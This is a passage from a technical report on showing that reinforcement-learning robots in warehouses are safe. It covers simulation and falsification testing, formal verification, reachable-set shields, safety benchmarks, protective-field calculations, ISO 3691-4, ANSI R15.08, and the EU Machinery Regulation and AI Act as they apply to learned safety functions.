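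Simulation can produce this many hours quickly. At one decision per second, 3 million hours are 10.8 billion decisions, which the simulator that Andersen and colleagues described in 2019 could produce in three hours. However, the resulting bound applies only to failures in the simulator. Robots can't collide in DMH-GYM or RWARE, so hours simulated there provide no evidence about collisions. ASRS-Lab does simulate collisions, but Andersen and colleagues report no comparison with real ones.

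Showing directly that simulated and real failure rates differ by less than one failure per million hours takes about as many real hours as testing the robot itself. Checking the parts of the simulator separately is more practical, because engineers can collect enough data on braking distances, walking speeds and missed detections on a real floor. These checks still leave out any hazard that nobody thought to model.

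Few studies directly compare collision rates in simulation and on real robots. With the camera-based filter by Yoo and colleagues, the robot hit a person in 10.8% of simulated runs and in 10 of 90 real ones, or 11.1%. The match is encouraging, but with only 90 real runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. The match is also weak evidence about how well simulation predicts much rarer failures, which may have different causes.

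Retraining restarts the count of failure-free hours because it can change every weight in the network, and the new policy may behave differently in rare situations even if it earns the same average reward. A new layout also restarts the count because it puts the old policy in new situations. If an operator of 1,000 robots updates the policy every week, each version runs for at most 168,000 robot-hours. Even with no failures, that supports only an upper limit of about 18 failures per million hours. Older evidence remains useful for parts that the update cannot affect, such as a separate emergency stop.

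### Searching for failures

Falsification looks for failures deliberately instead of waiting for them. An adversary controls something the robot doesn't, such as a person's path, and tries to defeat the safety system. Let h be the safety margin, for example the distance between robot and person minus 0.5 m. The adversary then looks for

$$\min_{w \in W} \; \min_{t} \; h(x_w(t))$$

Here w is one way the person might move, W is the set of movements the tester considers possible, and $x_w(t)$ is the resulting state at time t. If the search reaches a negative value, engineers can replay that failure and fix it.

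In *Falsification of Robot Safety Systems using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Andersson and Kara (2021) used RL to train such an adversary. They worked with the robot maker ABB and tested a simulation of its largest robot arm, which can lift 800 kg. The arm, which did not learn, followed a fixed path, slowed by 80% when a person entered a yellow zone, and stopped when a person entered a red one.

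The learner was the simulated person. At each step it could turn by up to 20 degrees and change its walking speed. It earned up to 0.5 per step for being close to the arm while the arm moved fast, and 100 for being hit by the moving arm. With a discount factor of 0.995, staying close forever is worth at most 0.5 / (1 − 0.995) = 100, so the learner could gain nothing by avoiding a collision to keep collecting the smaller reward.

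An earlier reward function also penalized the person for walking into the arm. The learner responded by standing still, so Andersson and Kara dropped the penalty and counted every hit by a moving arm. They reasoned that the arm should stop however recklessly a person behaves.

In a layout with a deliberate gap in the zones, the adversary found the gap after little over an hour of training. It also found that the heavy counterweight behind the arm's base could hit it. Andersson and Kara then extended the red zone over the arm's whole path. After three hours of training, the adversary still caused collisions by stepping into the zone too late for the arm to stop in time. From three starting positions it was hit at the base of the arm, and from a fourth by the tool at the end.

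A real installation could plausibly have this weakness, since a stop zone has to extend beyond the arm's path by at least the distance a person can walk while the arm brakes. But the result isn't evidence that ABB's product is unsafe. Andersson and Kara used their own version of the zone system, and its delay did not match the real one. Also, many of the hits were with the arm's predicted braking position, not with the arm itself.

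At a station modelled on one in an ABB factory, where people work beside robots and AGVs, the adversary was hit a few times during training but settled on behaviour that led to no collisions. Collisions were so rare in its training data that it had failed to learn how to cause them. Testing only the finished adversary would have revealed no failure, but Andersson and Kara knew about the earlier collisions and concluded that the station was not safe.

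If a search finds no failures, the system may be safe, the adversary may be bad at finding them, or W may leave out things people really do, such as crouching behind a pallet.

The trained adversary did not transfer well either. When Andersson and Kara added a red zone where it usually got hit, it still walked there and waited. It did the same after they moved the arm's path. When they trained an adversary on three layouts at once, it stood at one spot that earned it a little reward in all of them. A warehouse operator would probably have to train a new adversary for each layout and each new version of the robots' policy.

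### Proving bounds on the network itself

Formal verification can cover every input in a region at once. Take a tiny network that sets a robot's speed v from its distance d to the nearest obstacle:

$$v = \max(d - 0.5,\, 0) - \max(d - 1.5,\, 0)$$

The robot stands still at 0.5 m, drives faster as the distance d grows, and never exceeds 1 m/s. A verifier can try to prove this limit for all distances from 1.5 to 2.5 m by passing the whole interval through the network, which computes the speed v by subtracting one term from another. The first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the verifier can conclude only that v lies between 0 and 2 m/s. The true speed is exactly 1 m/s throughout the interval. The bound is loose because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same d.

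Splitting the interval into ten 10 cm pieces lowers the upper bound to 1.1 m/s. This is easy with one input, but splitting each of ten inputs into ten pieces produces 10 billion combinations. A PRIMAL2 robot has far more than ten inputs, because its map has 121 cells in each of several layers.

More exact methods work out whether each unit's output is zero or positive. With n undecided units, there are up to $2^n$ cases. One of the smaller networks in the Chalmers thesis had 64 hidden units, which gives up to 1.8 × 10^19 cases. Verification tools rule out most of them early, but the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case, so exact proofs are practical mainly for small networks or small regions of input. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) surveys current techniques for robots.

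A bound on the network's output is also only part of a safety proof. The robot's speed changes its next position, which changes the network's next input, so the verifier has to follow the network and the robot together over many steps. The set of possible states tends to grow at each step. The proof also starts from the sensor readings, so it can show that the robot slows down whenever its laser scanner measures an obstacle at 1 m, but not that the scanner will detect a person there.

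*ROVER* (2025) is about verifying robot policies as black boxes against requirements on behaviour over time, with a regulator involved. Black-box checks suit a regulator who has no access to the policy's neural network, but a finite number of runs can't prove anything about untried situations without further assumptions. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) verifies learned certificates, a family that includes learned barrier functions, dynamically instead of once in advance.

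### Proving only the part that overrides the policy

Engineers can avoid verifying the network if a simpler component checks each of its actions and can overrule it. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich calls this provably safe RL. The group's *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) introduced a shield for robot arms. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to other robots. Their check runs several times during each action that the policy chooses:

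1. Take one short time step of the motion that the policy wants, and add a complete braking manoeuvre after it.
2. Calculate every place the robot might occupy during this motion, allowing for delays and errors in measurement and control.
3. Calculate every place that people and other obstacles might reach in the same time.
4. If the two sets never overlap, carry out the step. Otherwise, carry out the braking manoeuvre that passed the previous check.

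A robot that starts at a standstill always has a verified way to stop, so the argument covers any number of steps.

Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s towards a person, can brake at 1 m/s², and repeats the check every 0.1 seconds. If it continues for one more step and then brakes, it stops after 1.1 seconds and 0.6 m. A person who walks at up to 1.6 m/s can cover 1.76 m in that time, so the robot may continue only if the gap is more than 2.36 m. At 0.5 m/s, a gap of about 1.14 m is enough. With the weaker brakes of the Megarover from Farrell's trials, a robot moving at 1 m/s would need almost 3.8 m, so it would have to slow down or stop often in a busy aisle.

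The guarantee also doesn't rule out a person walking into a stopped robot, because Thumm and colleagues count a stopped robot as safe. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often exclude unavoidable collisions caused by others from their definition of safety. This compromise suits a light robot in an open aisle better than a forklift that stops with its forks at shin height.

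Krasowski and colleagues state the central assumption that the model must be conformant, meaning that it covers every safety-relevant behavior of the real robot and its surroundings. The model may be much simpler than reality, and it may include behaviors that can't happen, as long as it doesn't leave out any safety-relevant ones that can. If no such model exists, the approach doesn't apply.

The same paper compares action masks with two ways to correct an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. *Projection*, which most safety filters use, substitutes the closest safe action. *Replacement* substitutes another safe action, chosen at random or by a backup controller. In tests with five RL algorithms on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, no method violated the safety rules, and replacement performed best on average. These results are useful for training, but they can't test the conformance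 assumption, because the researchers knew the simulators' dynamics.

Krasowski and colleagues also found that subtracting some reward for each correction improved training. But in a simulated navigation task, Thumm and colleagues found that a deduction of 0.01 did not reduce the number of interventions, while a deduction of 0.1 made the robot avoid interventions at the expense of its task. They therefore developed methods that look ahead over the whole action and change it before emergency braking becomes necessary.

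The tests used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target near a person, whose movements came from recordings. With the shield alone, the arm braked in 2.5% of the policy's steps, or about ten times in a full episode of 400 steps. Early in training, the rate reached 7.5%. Looking ahead reduced it to around 0.25%, or about one stop per episode, with little or no loss of performance. A constrained RL method that counted each stop toward its constraint failed to learn the task well. Fewer stops matter for safety as well as speed, since staff may be tempted to switch off a safeguard that keeps stopping the robot.

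Thumm and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a real six-joint arm in a human environment. They present the results in a video and don't report how many encounters, stops or contacts occurred, so the test shows that the check can run on hardware but doesn't provide a failure rate. They write that their sets guarantee safety both in simulation and in the real world. That follows only if the sets contain every delay, measurement error and human movement.

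*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that allows some contact between a robot arm and a person. The method classifies each possible contact by whether it could clamp a body part, then verifies that the arm's kinetic energy stays below the pain and injury thresholds for that part. In their experiments, the arm met these limits and worked significantly faster than with existing methods. Heavy warehouse robots would gain less from this approach, because a loaded 500 kg robot would have to slow to 0.1 m/s to have the same kinetic energy, 2.5 joules, as a 5 kg mass moving at 1 m/s.

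### What general benchmarks measure

Most safe RL algorithms have been evaluated on benchmarks that are much less like a warehouse than these tests. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides one of the broadest, with 16 algorithms and 54 simulated environments. In the navigation tasks, a simple robot drives to a goal, pushes a box or presses buttons. It incurs a cost when it enters a marked hazard, hits a pillar, disturbs a vase or touches a moving object. The score compares the average cost per episode with a limit.

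The algorithms often exceed even this limit. In the published results, Constrained Policy Optimization exceeded it in 12 of the 20 navigation tasks, and a Lagrangian version of the standard algorithm PPO exceeded it in 6. In some tasks, an algorithm met the limit but earned little reward. In one button task with a four-legged robot, for example, the Lagrangian method earned 1% of the reward of ordinary PPO.

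Ji and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per episode when they compared implementations of the algorithms. In Thumm's tests on Safety Gym, the older benchmark that Safety-Gymnasium extends, an episode lasted 1,000 steps. If each step took a second, a cost of 25 per episode would mean 90 unsafe steps an hour. A step inside a marked hazard isn't an injury, but that rate is still far higher than one dangerous failure per million hours. Safety-Gymnasium is useful for comparing learning algorithms, but it has no racks, loads or braking tests. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully covered constraints related to people and that their results may not transfer to real applications.

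In Safety Gym, Thumm and colleagues' reachable-set check prevented all collisions with obstacles, including moving ones. But they gave the check the exact position of every obstacle, because the simulated laser scanner could not detect objects hidden behind others. The result therefore doesn't show that the check would work with blind spots like those behind warehouse racks.

### Putting together a safety argument

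A pre-deployment safety argument has to connect the evidence to one site. It starts with a list of hazards, such as the six in the second section, because evidence about one rarely covers another. The reachable-set check addresses collisions with people but not deadlock or strain from fast picking. For each hazard, the argument includes the safeguard against it, the assumptions that safeguard depends on, the evidence for each assumption, and how the operator will notice if an assumption stops being true.

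For the robot in the braking example, part of the argument might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence before deployment | Monitoring in operation |
|---|---|---|
| People move at up to 1.6 m/s | Speeds recorded at the site, including during rush periods | Log any faster movement and enlarge the predicted area |
| The robot brakes at 1 m/s² or better | Tests with the heaviest load, worn wheels and a dusty floor | Measure every stop and lower the speed limit if braking weakens |
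| The sensors detect everyone in range | Trials with people crouching, carrying boxes and stepping out from behind racks | Compare two different sensors and stop if they disagree |
| Each check finishes within 0.1 seconds | Timing tests on the busiest floor | Brake automatically if a result is late |
| The map and software are the tested versions | Review and tests after each change | Refuse to start with any other version |

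The last row would have been relevant to the 2019 pallet accident, which followed a software change.

Splitting the safety argument into parts can also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a robot finds a person in its path once an hour, and the target is at most one collision per million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing the complete robot takes about 3 million encounters without a collision. The robot also meets the target if the policy and its filter together fail in at most one encounter in 1,000, and a separate stop fails in at most one in 1,000 of those cases. Supporting each of these rates takes only about 3,000 failure-free trials, although the combined confidence is somewhat below 95%.

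A separate stop can reduce the amount of testing needed, but only if it is tested in situations where the policy fails. These may be the hardest ones, such as a person in dark clothes stepping out from behind a rack. Suppose the policy and the stop each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If the same dusty lens blinds both, they fail together, and the combined risk could be close to one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. Multiplying the two probabilities therefore requires evidence that the failures have different causes.

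Operators should monitor near misses as well as accidents, because accidents are too rare to reveal a change in time. If the tests predicted one approach closer than 0.7 m in every 1,000 robot-hours, a fleet of 1,000 robots running around the clock should record about 24 a day. A day with 50 would be very unlikely by chance, and the operator could slow the whole fleet that evening while engineers looked for the assumption that had failed.

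## Certified stopping functions, standards and law

A mobile robot that works near people usually has two controllers. One plans the robot's motion and can run any software, including a policy trained by RL. The other, a safety controller, determines only whether the robot may keep moving. It uses a safety-rated laser scanner that monitors an area around the robot called the protective field. When something enters this field, the safety controller stops the robot regardless of the policy's commands.

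The policy can't cancel the certified stop, so engineers can retrain the policy without recertifying the stop. This works only if the safety controller is fully separate from the controller that runs the policy. For example, the length of the protective field usually depends on the robot's speed. The safety controller therefore has to measure the speed itself, because faulty planning software could report 0.5 m/s while the robot drives at 1.5 m/s.

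### How far the protective field has to reach

The robot and the person both keep moving until the robot has stopped. If the robot drives at speed v, reacts after time $t_r$ and brakes at rate a, and a person walks towards it at speed w, the field must reach at least

$$S = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + w\left(t_r + \frac{v}{a}\right)$$

At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², the robot travels 0.45 m before the brakes act and 1.125 m while braking. It therefore stops after 1.58 m and 1.8 seconds. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 2.88 m in that time, so the protective field must reach about 4.5 m. Designers then add margins for measurement errors, worn brakes and outstretched arms.

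| Robot speed | Time to stop | Robot travels | Person walks | Field before margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.6 s | 0.14 m | 0.96 m | 1.1 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.8 s | 0.28 m | 1.28 m | 1.6 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.3 s | 0.80 m | 2.08 m | 2.9 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.8 s | 1.58 m | 2.88 m | 4.5 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 2.3 s | 2.60 m | 3.68 m | 6.3 m |

More than half of each distance comes from the person's movement. A robot with a tall or loose load may have to brake gently to keep the load on, and braking at 0.5 m/s² lengthens the field needed at 1.5 m/s from 4.5 m to about 8 m.

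The formula assumes that the scanner has a clear view. Where someone can step out from behind a rack 1 m ahead and walk towards the robot, it must be driving at about 0.25 m/s or less to stop in time. Rewarding a policy for speed does not encourage it to slow down at such corners unless its designers include the stop, and the resulting delay, in training.

### ISO 3691-4 and the performance level

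The main international standard for these machines is ISO 3691-4. The current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), covers driverless trucks and lists AGVs, AMRs, "bots" and under-carts as examples. It doesn't apply to trucks guided solely by rails or other mechanical means, which probably excludes many rack shuttles and cube-storage robots. It also doesn't cover the additional hazards of freezers, public areas and dangerous loads such as acids.

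ISO 3691-4 is being revised. The Serbian standards institute, ISS (2023), lists the 2023 edition as published but due for revision, and the British institute, BSI, released a draft of the next edition on 17 June 2026 (*BS EN ISO 3691-4 Industrial trucks* (2026)). Germany's page for the same draft, DIN's *Industrial trucks* (2026), still lists it as a project.

*ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), by the certification company TÜV Rheinland, explains the 2020 edition, which lists 27 safety functions and sets minimum performance levels for them. Detecting people and controlling the brakes need level d, the parking brake needs only level b, and steering has no required level.

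Another standard, ISO 13849-1, defines the levels, which run from a to e. At level d, a safety function may fail dangerously once every 1 million to 10 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots running around the clock accumulates 8.76 million robot-hours a year, so it could have between about one and nine dangerous failures of that function each year. Such a failure injures someone only if a person is in the robot's way before the fault is detected.

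Manufacturers calculate these figures from component failure rates, circuit redundancy, and the share of faults that self-tests catch, so they don't have to observe millions of failure-free hours. This works for relays and scanners, but a neural network can overlook a person even when every component is working correctly, and the calculation doesn't account for such errors.

A performance level also doesn't measure how much the scanner can detect. The scanner can miss a person's arm above the scanning plane even when it is working correctly.

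Under the 2020 edition, the truck has to stop before it or its load touches a *stationary* person. TÜV Rheinland points out that the edition did not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. In the example at 1.5 m/s, a 1.58 m field would be enough for someone standing still. If that person were walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the two would meet after about half a second, with the robot still moving at nearly 1.3 m/s.

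The scope of the 2023 edition doesn't repeat this exclusion, but a warehouse operator should still ask the supplier what walking speed the field allows for. The 2020 rule was stricter than the older European standard, EN 1525, which required only a signal enabling the brakes to stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the assessment to cover the scanner and the brakes together.

Some tasks, such as driving a forklift's forks into a pallet, require the scanner to ignore part of its field. The 2020 edition allows a truck to travel at its rated speed in an area with more than half a metre of clearance on each side and ahead, provided detection is active. The limit falls to 0.3 m/s when detection is muted, and the area then needs floor markings or extra warnings. A learned policy must therefore not be able to mute the scanner on its own.

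The standard also applies to the building. ISO's 2023 edition has a mandatory annex on preparing the operating zones, tests for person detection, and a clause on commissioning (the checks before a system goes into service). ProcessOnline notes that the standard sets requirements for users of AGV systems as well as manufacturers. This makes sense because a truck that is safe in a wide aisle may become dangerous after someone moves a rack 30 cm closer.

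### The American standard and US law

The US standard for industrial mobile robots, ANSI/A3 R15.08, comes from the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry body. According to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, it has three parts:

1. *The robot (2020).* The manufacturer has to reduce the risks for an operating environment that it documents. ANSI's 2026 reaffirmation made no technical changes.
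2. *The installation (2023).* This part covers robots adapted to a particular site, and whole fleets.
3. *Daily use (2026).* This part sets out the responsibilities of the company that runs the robots.

A3 described the second part as guidance on integrating robots safely into industrial sites. *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, an article in the trade magazine EHS Today, explains that this part requires a risk assessment of the specific site before installation, covering hazards such as potholes, low obstructions and tight passages. The third part, which A3 (2026) published on 23 April, adds "management of change", meaning that users must manage the risks when the robots or their surroundings change.

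Management of change is particularly relevant to RL because a retrained policy can make a robot drive differently on an unchanged floor. It would also apply to a software change like the one that preceded the 2019 pallet accident. But the standard can't ensure that anyone carries out the review. ANSI also states that the first part is primarily for structured and semi-structured workplaces where people have been trained in how to behave around the robots. A temporary worker on a first shift may not have had that training.

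These standards are not laws. OSHA has long relied on general duties and rules for other equipment rather than a robot-specific standard. US law requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. A published standard can help show that a hazard was recognised, but it is not official approval of the robot's policy.

*Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, discusses the related question of using AI to find workplace hazards. The firm says that if the software fails to flag an unusual hazard, such as a crane at a warehouse, the employer can't credibly use the missing alert as an excuse. The firm also warns against treating a low risk score as decisive, since a task with a clean record can become dangerous when conditions change. The same reasoning would probably apply to a robot policy with a good simulation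 record.

### Learned safety functions under the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions explains that a correction moved the date from 14 January. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. Software can be a safety component if a company sells it separately for such a function and its failure would endanger people.

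For most machines, the manufacturer can assess conformity itself. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories that an independent body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. Another is machines with such systems built in.

The classification therefore depends on whether the learned system performs a safety function. An RL policy that plans routes, with a conventional scanner and safety controller beneath it, wouldn't put a robot in either category, but a learned camera system that stops the robot when it recognises a person could.

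It is less clear how the rule applies to a network that engineers train once and then freeze, because its behaviour came from machine learning but no longer evolves. The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so a manufacturer could argue that the category covers only systems that keep learning. This reading would exclude most learned person detectors, although a frozen network can miss people as easily as one that keeps learning.

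The regulation also sets criteria for requiring independent assessment of a product category, which must present a serious inherent risk and meet at least one further condition. Two of those conditions, missing technical standards and uncertain methods of risk assessment, fit learned safety functions well. The European Commission can move a category off the stricter list, so the requirement could be relaxed as methods improve.

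The risk assessment for a machine with self-evolving behaviour has to consider what it may do after it is sold, including where it moves and which tasks it takes on. The software also has to record data each time it makes a safety decision, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the farm machinery association CEMA. These records could help investigators tell a bad decision from a failed sensor, which isn't possible from the published accident totals.

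A change after sale counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures, such as guards that involve altering the safety control system. A weekly policy update that the manufacturer planned from the start wouldn't meet this definition, even if it made the robots drive closer to people. The original risk assessment therefore must set limits for every future version of the policy.

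A firm that builds machines for its own use also counts as a manufacturer under the regulation, so Amazon would have the same duties for its own robots in European warehouses. The regulation excludes machines made specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, but a trial in a working warehouse probably wouldn't qualify.

### How the AI Act applies after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Machines with AI in a safety function could have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In May 2026, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) described a plan to avoid this overlap by leaving such machines to the sector's own rules. The EU adopted the amendments in July, and they entered into force on the 27th, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

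The amendments move machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex, so only a few of the Act's provisions apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The requirements should apply by 2 August 2028, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

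This could leave a gap of about 18 months between the start of the Machinery Regulation and the new AI requirements. During that time, the regulation's own safety requirements and independent assessments apply, and manufacturers may use technical standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. The French body EUROGIP argues in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the effect depends on the detailed rules the Commission writes. That caution seems right, since the level of protection is hard to judge before those rules exist.

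The amendments also narrow what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. According to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for automation, efficiency or performance don't, even inside a regulated product.

Most of the learned routing and assignment described earlier would therefore fall outside the definition. This is reasonable for collisions with people if a certified stop works independently. But a routing policy that causes frequent jams can endanger the workers who go in to clear them. The machine's general risk assessment should cover that hazard even if the policy is labelled "performance optimisation".

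### Which learned systems are in commercial use?

Amazon's Proteus shows that large companies are willing to put mobile robots among workers. Its deployment isn't evidence that RL controls the robot, because a robot can work among people using conventional planning and a certified stop. DeepFleet doesn't confirm that Amazon uses RL either, since Amazon presented RL only as a possible later step.

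Clearer evidence of learned control in live warehouses comes from picking. The Polish company Nomagic says it has deployed a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reports the company's claim that interventions caused by the robots fell by about half. Fewer interventions could mean that people have to approach the robots less often, but this self-reported figure isn't an injury rate. It also doesn't show that Nomagic used RL, because engineers can train such a model entirely on recorded demonstrations.

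Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. In November 2026, the logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik announced plans for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that joint trials to validate safety and technical requirements will begin in 2027, with the first deployment in North America planned for late that year. The rollout depends on the trial results, so the announcement is evidence of commercial interest but not yet of safety.

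Nvidia is developing Halos, a safety framework for robots that work close to people. Business Report, relaying Bloomberg, describes a combination of onboard computers, external sensors and software that keeps evaluating the surroundings. If one system misreads a situation, another can intervene. The account describes what Nvidia intends to build and gives no measured rate of failures to detect people.

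None of these examples shows that an RL policy controls mobile robots among warehouse workers, or that stopping the robots is left to a learned system alone.

### The dispute over AI in the safety function

EHS Today argues that AI should never decide whether a robot stops before it reaches a worker, because AI behaves unpredictably in unusual situations and nobody may be able to explain its decision afterwards. The article compares a perception error in a 3,000-pound vehicle to a chatbot's invented answer. It accepts AI for navigation and routing but argues that the stop should follow defined logic that engineers can verify.

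A person detector has a much narrower task than a chatbot, and engineers can count how often it fails, so the comparison between them is weak. A better argument is that component failure rates can't show that a network will recognise people, and showing a sufficiently low failure rate by testing alone takes millions of hours. In a discussion of computer vision for workplace safety, the logistics company DHL acknowledges that a prediction is never fully certain and that glass and shiny surfaces cause problems. Shiny surfaces are common in warehouses, which contain plenty of shrink-wrap and polished metal.

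Learned perception could fill some of the gaps left by conventional scanners. A planar scanner sweeps a single horizontal plane, usually close to the floor, so it can detect a standing person's legs but miss an arm reaching down from a ladder. It also can't tell a person from a pallet or judge where the person is going. A learned camera system could recognise a person from the head and shoulders and start slowing the robot earlier.

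Predicting people's movements could also prevent unnecessary stops. Researchers at Örebro University in Sweden say they can predict movements in a warehouse up to a minute ahead, according to etn.se. Their robots plan around a person's expected path, whereas today's robots often stop. The predictions are useful for choosing a route, but they don't justify shortening the protective field, because someone who changes their mind can walk 96 m in a minute at 1.6 m/s.

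A learned detector can help without replacing the certified stop. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters the scanner misses 20 people because they are outside its scanning plane, and a learned detector using cameras catches 18 of them. If the detector can trigger stops but can't cancel the scanner's, the number of missed people falls from 20 to 2, though its false alarms cause delays.

If the network can also cancel stops that it classifies as unnecessary, its errors become dangerous. Wrongly cancelling one stop in 100 would affect about 10 of the 980 people the scanner detected, bringing the total missed to 12, which is still fewer than the 20 missed by the scanner alone. Wrongly cancelling one in 20 would raise the total to 51. Letting the network cancel stops therefore requires much stronger evidence about its error rate than letting it add them.

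This makes "never" too strong a rule for using learned perception, but it is a sensible rule for removing the certified stop today. Even a network that only adds stops can weaken safety if managers trust it enough to run the robots faster. Because the network's purpose is to prevent injuries, EU law may also treat it as a safety function, which can require extra assessment. Some manufacturers might then leave out a useful camera to avoid the cost.

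### Accidents that a certified stop can't prevent

Loads are one gap in what certified stopping functions cover. ISO 3691-4 counts the load as part of the area a truck sweeps, but a floor-level scanner may not detect an obstacle in the path of an overhanging pallet. Hard braking can also throw a load off the truck. The standard has no safety requirements for towed trailers.

EHS Today uses the 2018 bear-repellent accident to argue that a safety system has to account for what a robot carries. The argument is sound, although the official investigation didn't establish that the machine involved was a robot.

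Stopping a humanoid can be dangerous because a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, whereas a wheeled robot normally stays where it is. EHS Today gives humanoid weights of up to 150 pounds (68 kg). If the centre of mass of a robot that heavy drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 530 joules, roughly 16 times the robot's kinetic energy when it walks at 1 m/s.

To stop safely, a humanoid robot needs power and working balance control until it has sat down or reached another stable position. If a learned policy keeps the robot upright, that policy becomes part of the safety function, and engineers can no longer leave it uncertified and rely on a simple power cut. According to the article, safety standards for humanoids are only beginning to take shape.

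A robot that stops in a narrow aisle also blocks the others, and someone may have to walk in to move it. The robot's protective stop doesn't halt a second vehicle approaching that person, which is how the man in the 2021 AGV accident broke his leg. Maintenance work needs a way to stop every vehicle that can reach the area and keep them all stopped until the worker has left.

A certified stopping function does not protect workers from injuries caused by the pace of work, because a person at a picking station can strain their back without entering a robot's protective field.
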